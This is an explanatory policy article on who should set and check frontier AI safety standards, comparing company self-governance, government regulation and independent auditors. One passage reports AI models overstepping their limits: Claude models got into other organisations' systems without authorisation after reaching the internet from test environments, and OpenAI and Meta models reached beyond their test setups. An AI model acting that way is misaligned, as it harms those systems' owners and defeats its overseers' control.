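# Who should set and check AI safety standards: companies, governments or independent verifiers

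## Writing a standard, checking it and enforcing it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A single frontier model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about virology, so the possible harms range from a faulty program to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers test for such harms before they release a model. They set out in a safety framework which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. They often publish each model's test results in a report called a system card.

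Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they earn money by releasing them. People who work on AI policy therefore disagree about who should set safety standards and who should check that developers meet them. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document, unveiled by President Trump, promising to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the steps are voluntary and the document signalled no government regulation for now. A promise to work with an auditor does not settle which standard the auditor will apply or what happens to a model that fails it.

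### Three jobs

People sometimes ask who should be the "arbiter" of AI safety, a word that combines three jobs. The first is to write the standard, a stated requirement with a threshold or procedure against which others can judge a model or a company's conduct. The second is to check whether the model or company meets it. The third is to act on the result, whether by allowing a release, delaying it, fining the company or ordering a model off the market.

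A single body can write a standard, check compliance and enforce it, as a developer does when it follows its own safety framework without outside oversight. Older industries tend to divide the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of company accounts, which private auditors examine while public authorities set the rules and punish violations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes technical standards but issues no certificates, according to its public guide, *Conformity assessment*. A company that wants a certificate must go to an outside body.

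Miles Brundage makes nearly the same division in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. He argues that governing frontier AI requires standards for safety and security, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. His "incentives" include more than legal enforcement. He would like to see federal fines, but he also lists purchasing rules, investors' checks before a large loan, insurers' criteria and consumers' choices. He notes that readers can accept this scheme and still disagree with him about who should provide the incentives.

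### Terms for checking

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as a measurement of some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it, such as how many virology questions the model answers correctly. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which can include both evaluations and verification. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside examination with deep access to non-public information, and in December 2025 they found that auditing of this kind did not yet exist. At the time, most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary user.

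It also matters who does the checking. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC, classifies checkers by their relation to the product. The right-hand column below applies its definitions to frontier AI.

| Type of check | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | The provider, or an outside firm that acts for the provider and under its control | A developer runs its own biology tests, or pays a consultant to run them to its instructions |
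| Second-party | A body with a user's interest in the product | A government department tests a model before buying it |
| Third-party | A body independent of the provider and with no user's interest | A non-profit evaluator chooses its own methods and publishes its own report |

A check by an outside firm is still a first-party check if the developer controls the firm's work. ISO/IEC give a regulator that protects consumers as an example of a second party, because it represents users' interests. Writers on AI use these terms more loosely. Brundage and colleagues, for example, count tests by government institutes as third-party assessment. The looser usage is harmless for most purposes, but it can hide that a government may be a large customer for the models it tests.

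The name for the result of a check also depends on who issues it. A company's statement that its own product meets the requirements is a declaration, while the same statement from a third party is a certification. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a checking body is competent and impartial. None of these is in itself a legal guarantee.

In the debate about AI, independent verification means that a body the developer does not control confirms the developer's safety claims. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A firm that no developer controls may still not be impartial if it hopes for another contract next year.

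### One claim, followed through

Suppose Company A announces that its new model gives no meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. The announcement is partly a report of test results and partly a forecast of what others will manage to do with the model after its release. ISO/IEC use different terms for checking these two kinds of claim. Verification confirms that claims about past events and results are true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An outsider can therefore verify Company A's test results, but nobody can do more than confirm that its forecast is plausible.

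"Meaningful" assistance has no natural cut-off, and in current practice the developer picks one. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. The higher "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company quantifies the "High" threshold using four tests of laboratory skill, each with an indicative pass mark based on the performance of human experts.

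One of the tests consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates the biological abilities of models. OpenAI set the mark at 31%, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%. Another test, with a mark of 80%, covers practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many of the questions, and a refusal can conceal an ability. OpenAI therefore also calculated a score that counts refusals as successes, which was 90%. Whether Astra exceeded the mark depended on how OpenAI counted refusals, and OpenAI had also set the mark. It took the cautious approach of counting them as successes, found Astra above the mark on three of the four tests and treated the model as High.

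Someone else writing the standard might have set a different threshold. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it judged that the model's tendency to give concepts but withhold practical detail probably limited its help to novices, but that it might still assist experienced people. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the later model gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", meaning that it made experts more capable at work with both peaceful and harmful applications, although it still needed human judgement. Company A's announcement could therefore be accurate about novices but wrong about experts, even though the model and test results are the same.

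Legislators might define the threshold by harm rather than by test scores. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk this way. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the model's assistance must be of a kind "not otherwise publicly available". That condition supplies a baseline that Company A's announcement lacks. But no score on a virology test converts directly into a probability of 50 deaths, so whoever makes the conversion has considerable influence over the result.

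**Who ran the tests?** If only Company A's staff ran them, the check is first-party, however careful it was. Outside testers bring other expertise and have less reason to want the model to pass, but they work within the terms the developer grants. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off so that the testers could see more of the model's underlying ability. In addition to the standard tests, three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. They did not test systematically for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), so they could not say whether a determined user would defeat the safeguards. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra, but that SecureBio got only four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. Under a standard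 that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more business days are often necessary.

**Who saw the evidence?** Company A cannot publish everything, because a detailed account of which dangerous questions the model answered well would help an attacker, and some of the rest is commercially sensitive. The public will therefore usually read a summary and has to trust whoever saw the full record. Under SecureBio's published practices, a developer may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report but cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, with a shorter version for everyone else. If Company A had kept the evidence to itself, an outsider could check only whether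 its announcement matched its own summary.

An evaluator that disagrees with Company A can publish a critical report if its contract allows, but it cannot stop the release. Unless a law provides otherwise, that decision belongs to Company A, which also bears the cost of delay. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding and review by a court. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending after its referral to House committees on 23 July 2026.

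The bill would also divide up the other jobs. Congress would define catastrophic risk, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, large developers would write the frameworks, and government-licensed private verifiers would assess the very largest developers. These roles would overlap somewhat, because a verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is so open that the verifier would in effect be writing part of the standard.

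### Four claims that can come apart

One influential position on all this combines four claims:

1. Companies should argue for safety rules but should not set them alone.
2. People outside a company need to check its safety claims.
3. Non-profit groups cannot afford the computing power that checking takes, so government must fund it.
4. Government must build the capacity to do the checking or to oversee those who do.

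Much of the support for outside checking comes from within the industry. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022) asked the US Senate for public computing resources that outsiders could use to examine frontier models. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, called for outside testing with government funding in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) goes further and asks for a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That accusation is about who writes the rules, and anyone who believes it has, if anything, more reason to want outsiders to check Anthropic's test results.

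These claims are often defended together, but a person can accept any one of them and reject another. For example, someone could support outside checking (claim 2) without supporting any limit on companies writing their own rules (claim 1). Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor can hold a company to its own policies as well as to the law or industry practice. But a company can promise very little. If Company A had announced only that it thought about biological risk before release, an auditor could confirm the statement without making the public any safer.

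In the reverse combination, public authorities write the threshold and companies declare that they have met it. Brundage and colleagues see the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case of excessive self-certification, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns even though aviation had long-established public rules.

The funding claim (claim 3) is the easiest to separate from the others because, even if non-profit groups cannot pay for the computing power, government is only one possible payer. Developers, insurers, investors and philanthropists could also pay, and a commercial auditor could charge fees. METR, a non-profit evaluator, already uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power it consumes, and has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. So the case for public money has to rest on independence as well as cost.

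Public funding also doesn't require public testing (claim 4). A government could fund private evaluators and employ few testers itself, or it could oversee auditors paid by industry. Claim 4 is two claims joined by "or". Brundage and colleagues want governments to accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, but doubt that most governments can build and keep enough expertise to do the bulk of the auditing themselves.

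The main alternatives divide the work of writing, checking and enforcing standards differently. Under company self-governance, developers write their own frameworks, test against them and decide whether to release. A government regulator would set the requirements, inspect or test the models, and be able to penalise developers or block releases. With licensed private verifiers, the state approves private firms to do the assessment and keeps enforcement for itself. Under an insurance model, insurers that cover a developer's losses can charge more, or refuse cover, when safety practices are poor. But insurers need verified information about the risk to set that price, and some currently exclude AI-related harm from their policies.

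## Whether companies should write the standards they are judged by

A company has several options between arguing for a safety rule and setting one alone. It can draft the text of a bill, sit on the committee that fills in the technical detail, or publish a safety framework that a law later obliges it to follow. Which of these are acceptable depends on what, if anything, is wrong with companies writing their own standards.

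### The case for company-written standards

Defenders of company-written standards argue that developers know the most about their models, that they can revise a standard faster than a legislature can, and that unworkable rules don't protect anyone. All three claims are at least partly true.

Developers know things about their models that others don't. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and used to work on AI policy at Google, noted in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that company staff often have access to more advanced models than the public does, and so see problems earlier. Rules written without their input would be based on older models. But governments also have relevant knowledge that companies lack. In its March 2024 essay on third-party testing, Anthropic accepted that some national-security tests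 involve classified information, so only certain governments can run them properly. Knowing how a model behaves also doesn't settle how much risk other people should have to bear. A company's virologists can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but they have no special authority on whether that is too much. Developers' expertise is a good reason to consult them and make them disclose what they know, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

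The argument from speed has appealed to both the Biden and Trump administrations. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model, but is it enough*, traced it to July 2023, when President Biden obtained voluntary safety pledges from many of the same companies on the grounds that federal rules could not keep pace with new models. Laws are also hard to undo, as Anthropic observed in its essay, so a threshold that suited one generation of models could remain in force for years after it stopped making sense.

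However, a legislature can leave revisions to an agency. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Companies can also loosen their own standards as quickly as they can tighten them. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories of the Biden pledges whether they would stick to them (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment doesn't break a pledge, and MIT Technology Review had found some progress on testing and cybersecurity a few months earlier. But the pledges contained few explicit rules to hold a company to.

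Companies' freedom to revise their controls at any time also did not prevent a run of incidents in 2026, though a statute might have done no better. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. According to Sanger, companies discovered nearly all such cases after the fact.

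Unworkable rules are also a danger. According to Anthropic's essay, a test that is easy to run but measures safety badly achieves nothing, while an accurate test that is very hard to run favours companies with money. The company suggested practice runs, sometimes overseen by a third party, before any test becomes compulsory. It also suggested a fast automated screening, with a thorough expert examination only where the screening finds a possible problem. Developers would have to take part in all of this, but someone else could decide what counts as a pass.

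### The case against

A developer that writes its own standard has a motive to make it lenient. Sanger compares AI with medicines and aircraft, where a manufacturer may not approve its own drug or certify its own plane. The comparison is more about checking standards than writing them, and the 737 MAX disasters complicate the aviation example. But the motive for leniency is at least as strong when a company writes the standard, because a lenient standard helps it with all its models, while a lenient examiner helps it with only one.

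Mehta replies that companies have their own reasons to be careful. They want people to use their products, the public is sceptical of AI, and many employees worry about the risks. There is some evidence for this. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in late September 2026. But customers can respond only to what they can see, so a company's reputation depends on appearing safe, and competition pushes companies to be less careful. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the same reporters that the race between companies was driving unsafe decisions, with the public bearing the consequences.

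Companies also lack a public mandate, as they acknowledge. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, assigns rule-making to democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone". Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was "not an impartial actor" on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, and that it lacked the legitimacy to say what was acceptable in them. Anthropic mainly develops closed models, so limits on open ones would fall largely on its competitors. The same reasoning extends beyond open models, because almost any safety rule burdens some developers more than others, and no developer is impartial about that.

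Plenty of useful standards have no mandate either, including TCP/IP, the standard at the heart of the internet, which nobody voted on. But Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that such industry standards usually cover how a technology works and seldom its effects on the people who depend on it. A mandate matters more when a standard determines how much danger outsiders will live with. Outsiders have views on this, and in a September 2026 poll cited in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

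Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-maker or checker comes to favor the interests of those it oversees. People often raise it as an objection to government regulation, and Anthropic conceded in 2024 that a well-funded AI company could capture almost any policy. Letting companies write the rules doesn't solve this problem, because it gives them from the start the influence they would have gained through capture.

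Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of regulatory capture. The first is seeking strict rules to keep competitors out. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He called this a personal opinion and named no company, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss slowing down. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. Gomez competes with those companies, so he is not impartial either.

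The opposite accusation is that companies lobby to weaken strict rules. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) described a pattern in which proposals for binding review become voluntary after contact with industry. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly called Trump in August to raise concerns about a national AI regulator. By early September, the White House was considering two models. One was a regulator funded by the firms it oversaw, similar to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Both accusations can be true, because the companies do not all want the same thing.

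Anthropic warned in 2024 that industry-led consortia might favour rules with high compliance costs for everyone, which large companies can afford more easily. Its 2026 framework would therefore cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. These conditions would exempt start-ups. But Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Such a threshold would cover a small company with a dangerous model, so the exemption for small firms works only while dangerous models remain expensive to train.

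### Where advocating ends and setting begins

Companies can contribute to standards despite these objections, but it is reasonable to leave the final decision to someone else. A company is only advocating for a standard if someone independent of the company can reject or rewrite the proposal before it takes effect, and understands it well enough to judge it without relying on the company's word. Otherwise the company is setting the standard, even if a public body has the formal power to refuse it.

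**Lobbying for or against a bill or order** is advocacy, even when it succeeds. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give federal agencies access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* describes how he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after reported calls from Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become mandatory in practice. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta denied swaying the decision and said the conversations came afterwards. Some companies had wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, while OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported the order. The president could still have signed, whoever called him. A better complaint is that, if the reports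 are right, he heard from a few interested people in private and nobody could answer them. Disclosing such contacts would address that without restricting what companies may ask for.

**Drafting the text** is harder to classify because the answer depends on what happens to the draft. If a legislature can hold hearings on a company's draft bill, amend it and vote it down, the company has only advocated, however much of its wording survives. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 went through fewer steps. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner where Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, discussed concerns about AI regulation. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which summarises Gold's report, adds that Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang,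 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and shared a draft with other executives before the meeting with Trump. Trump later released the result as a White House accord. If that account is complete, the companies settled the wording and the government put its name to it, which counts as setting the standard, though it is a mild case because the accord applies only to those who signed.

Whether AI companies should sit on a standards committee depends on the subject and on who else votes. Brookings notes that industry typically controls technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, which lets AI models use outside tools, and a protocol for communication between AI agents. Outsiders lose little if engineers at AI companies settle such matters. But a committee that decides how much help a model may give with a pathogen needs members who do not sell models, or a public authority that must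 adopt its standard before it takes effect. Antitrust law is probably less of an obstacle than Amodei's request for a waiver suggests. OpenAI's top lobbyist said the companies could discuss safety without a waiver, and several experts told reporters that existing law allows competitors to share information about cybersecurity.

**A safety framework that a law makes binding** is the hardest case. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would require large developers to "develop, publish, and follow" a safety framework, much as California's SB 53 already does. Each developer would certify every year that it had complied, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The law would list what the framework must contain, such as how the developer evaluates each risk and which corporate officer is accountable, but the developer would write the content and could change it later. Each developer would therefore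 decide how demanding its own standard is, which rewards developers for promising less.

An external limit would change this. Under one option in Anthropic's proposal, an agency could act when the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer had fully followed its framework. The framework would then be much closer to advocacy, because it would explain how the company intends to stay within a public limit.

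### What Anthropic and OpenAI would leave to government

In a 2024 essay, Anthropic called self-governance "insufficient" because it relies on decisions by individual private companies. It asked for a small set of legally required tests where industry has poor incentives to govern itself. By June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed proposals for federal law. Both oppose letting companies decide alone, but they differ on how large a role others should have.

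| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework? | Each developer, covering points that the law specifies | Each developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| Who evaluates models from outside? | An independent evaluator at first; a government body could later add to this work or take it over | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, before release, plus assessors it certifies |
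| Who decides on release? | The developer, though an agency could have power to seek fines or a ban on further releases | The developer; CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release |
| What if there is too little time to evaluate? | The agency could treat this as a violation by the developer | If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release without penalty |
| What happens to state law? | It stays unless federal rules are at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals, and any override should be narrow | Congress overrides state laws on the same frontier risks |

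OpenAI would gain a single national rulebook, protection from delays and freedom from a government veto. Its principle that democratic governments must determine the rules is hard to reconcile with a testing body that can never stop a release. OpenAI's practical argument is that CAISI needs staff, funding and credibility first, and should receive new responsibilities gradually. That supports a deadline, and perhaps a delay before CAISI gets stronger powers, but it isn't a reason for the developer to keep the final decision once CAISI is competent.

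Anthropic would gain in a different way, because its rivals would have to do work that it already does voluntarily. The required framework would also resemble its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it says several competitors have imitated. To guard against overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency be allowed to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. That would leave the critical judgement to the developer and the evaluator. But Anthropic does not want compliance with federal rules to confer immunity from lawsuits, and it would let states keep legislating if Congress passed a weak law. Neither position makes its business easier, so its proposal is hard to explain as self-interest alone, although the company would still write the document by which others mostly judge it.

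### The offer at the G7

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, AI executives proposed to governments that they share the work of setting standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body working closely with the "international democratic community". Amodei urged countries not to adopt diverging rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine". Companies that sell worldwide have a commercial interest in common rules, because they would rather meet one standard than dozens. But common rules would also help governments that cannot evaluate frontier models themselves.

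Brookings, which discloses Google and Meta among its donors, replied in July that the G7 should accept the offer with two changes: governments and civil society must help write the standards, and the results must be enforceable. It also wanted the standards to cover how companies treat competitors and customers, including access to computing power, as well as technical matters. This broader scope would make the body more useful to the public but probably slower, because it would have to deal with competition policy as well as biological risk.

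Brookings took its precedents from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks blacklisting in the financial markets. National regulators enforce Basel III, the bank capital rules that followed the 2008 crisis. These examples show that international standards can have force without a treaty. They are less helpful on whether companies should help write the standards, because public officials wrote both sets and the banks lobbied from outside.

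### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 met neither of Brookings' conditions, because civil society was not a party to it and compliance is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended the White House meeting without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder.

The accord has four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models. An internal team should make sure that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should independently assess whether it does. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

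The signers make nearly every decision about what this means in practice. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no penalties, supervising agency or detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. The text requires "robust" controls and monitoring of "alignment" but defines neither word, as the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky pointed out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The companies will write the missing standards at regular meetings with one another. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that this lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

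The pact's verbs are also weak. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States notes that the signers "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The official found a firm "will" only in the promise to meet and establish standards. That reading is slightly harsh, because the signers also state that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

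The most developed defence comes from the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It argues that companies can adapt their controls as models change, and can choose a capable auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the audit record would help a court tell negligence from an honest accident. The FTC could also punish a company that breaks its public promise, because US law prohibits deceptive business practices. Mehta likewise identified this as the main means of enforcement. News of an FTC investigation of AI developers came the day after the signing, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

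But deception law can hold a company only to what it promised. If the company decides what "robust" means, choosing a definition that is easy to meet is unlikely to break that promise. The Cato Institute concedes that no agency or document determines whether controls are robust, and that smaller firms had no say in rules that courts might later treat as industry custom. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

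The Trump administration had several reasons for preferring self-policing. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", and called the accord "morally binding". On the day of the signing he also promised never to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and described its development as a race with China that has no second place. The administration had already made the China argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, where it held that a hands-off policy would best ensure an American victory, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

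The race with China is a serious argument against rules that delay releases for months. It is a much weaker argument against a public body deciding what the auditors should look for, since the companies have already agreed to the audits. The administration also did not rule out legislation. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise.

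On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) reports from the White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies made a softer commitment on board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by the same date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

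The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But each company still writes its own internal standards. A company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably apply, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing an audit.

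## Whether governments should write the standards

The companies that signed the White House accord will decide for themselves how strict their internal standards are. The main argument for letting government decide instead is that people outside the companies bear the risk. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and they had no part in the decision to release it. They can vote out a legislator who accepted too much risk on their behalf, and they can challenge an agency in court. They have much less influence over a company, especially if they don't buy its products.

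This argument applies even if developers know more about AI than government does. An engineer can tell a city how likely a bridge is to fail in a flood, but the city decides how small that chance must be before it opens the bridge. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, takes this view in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for federal law. The blueprint would give developers a real say in the content of safety standards but have government write them.

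### Values and measurement

Tests can measure how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but they can't settle how much help is too much, because that is a question of values. In a simple division of labour, a legislature would set the acceptable risk and technical bodies would design the tests.

ARI proposes something similar. In its view, government could delegate checking whether a developer follows its own published framework, because that is a technical matter, but should never delegate checking whether the framework is good enough, because that affects public policy.

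However, some thresholds involve both kinds of question. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Each classifier blocks a request when its level of suspicion reaches a cutoff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cutoff low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch.

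Suppose a million requests include 100 from attackers. A lenient cutoff stops 90 of the attackers and refuses 5,000 legitimate users. A strict one stops 99 and refuses 50,000. The strict cutoff therefore refuses 5,000 more legitimate users for each extra attacker it stops. Such numbers can be measured, but whether the trade is worthwhile is a value judgement.

Before anyone could measure the classifier's error rates, someone had to decide which requests were attacks. A criminal and the owner of a piece of software may use identical words to ask a model to find flaws in it. A tester who counts all such requests as harmful will get different error rates from one who counts them as routine work, so the measurements depend on a judgement about which uses of the model matter. The value judgement also depends on the measurements, because nobody can choose a sensible trade-off without knowing what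 the classifier can achieve.

A government that sets the acceptable level of risk but leaves all the measuring to companies lets them make part of the decision. To keep control of that part, officials would have to examine how a company labels its test cases and where it sets its cutoffs.

### Objections to government standards

One objection is that government knows too little. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and has since joined OpenAI, wrote in June 2026 that nobody he knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, officials had hired a director for CAISI who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, as saying that officials had hired none of the experts they needed because they had dismissed the risks.

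If Khan is right, the ignorance came from a choice that government can reverse. Government can also borrow expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. A law can require developers to disclose what they know. But these remedies take time, and a regulator that cannot understand a disclosure will tend to accept the company's interpretation of it.

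Another objection is that government moves too slowly. Legislatures often act only after a disaster, as the United States did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Ball warned in June that a safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September.

Lawmakers can leave updates to an agency. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* does this cautiously, requiring the state's Department of Technology to assess each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definitions in California's AI law still fit the technology. The department can only recommend changes. ARI would let a federal regulator revise the standards on a fixed cycle, provided that it never lowered the level of safety already reached. This would stop companies from getting standards lowered through lobbying, but it would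 also make an overcautious standard hard to undo. ARI would allow looser technical requirements as safety science improves, as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink. However, measuring that margin is itself a contested technical judgement.

The objection about political misuse is harder to answer. The James Madison Institute argues that a White House that vets models before release can hold up a company's revenue and extract concessions in return for approval. Adam Conner similarly writes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that, under secret rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. His example is hypothetical, but Anthropic has had a real dispute with the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the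 company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides went to court.

Legal limits would make such misuse easier to detect and reverse. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that officials produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend public access to a model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. Some danger would remain, because officials could still choose which company to investigate first. Keeping government out of writing AI standards would not remove that danger either, since the Trump administration forced Fable 5 off the market without any AI statute.

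The objections apply with different force to the three arrangements that governments have tried.

| | US executive order, June 2026 | California, New York and Illinois laws | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges how much risk is acceptable? | Federal officials, case by case | Each developer, in its safety framework | Each developer, subject to review by the European Commission |
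| Can the public read the rules? | The order, but not the testing framework | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks from outside? | Federal agencies, if the developer takes part | An auditor every year from 2028, in Illinois only | External evaluators, with exceptions, and the Commission |
| What penalty can follow? | None in the order itself, though officials have used export controls | In California, up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

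### Case-by-case decisions in Washington

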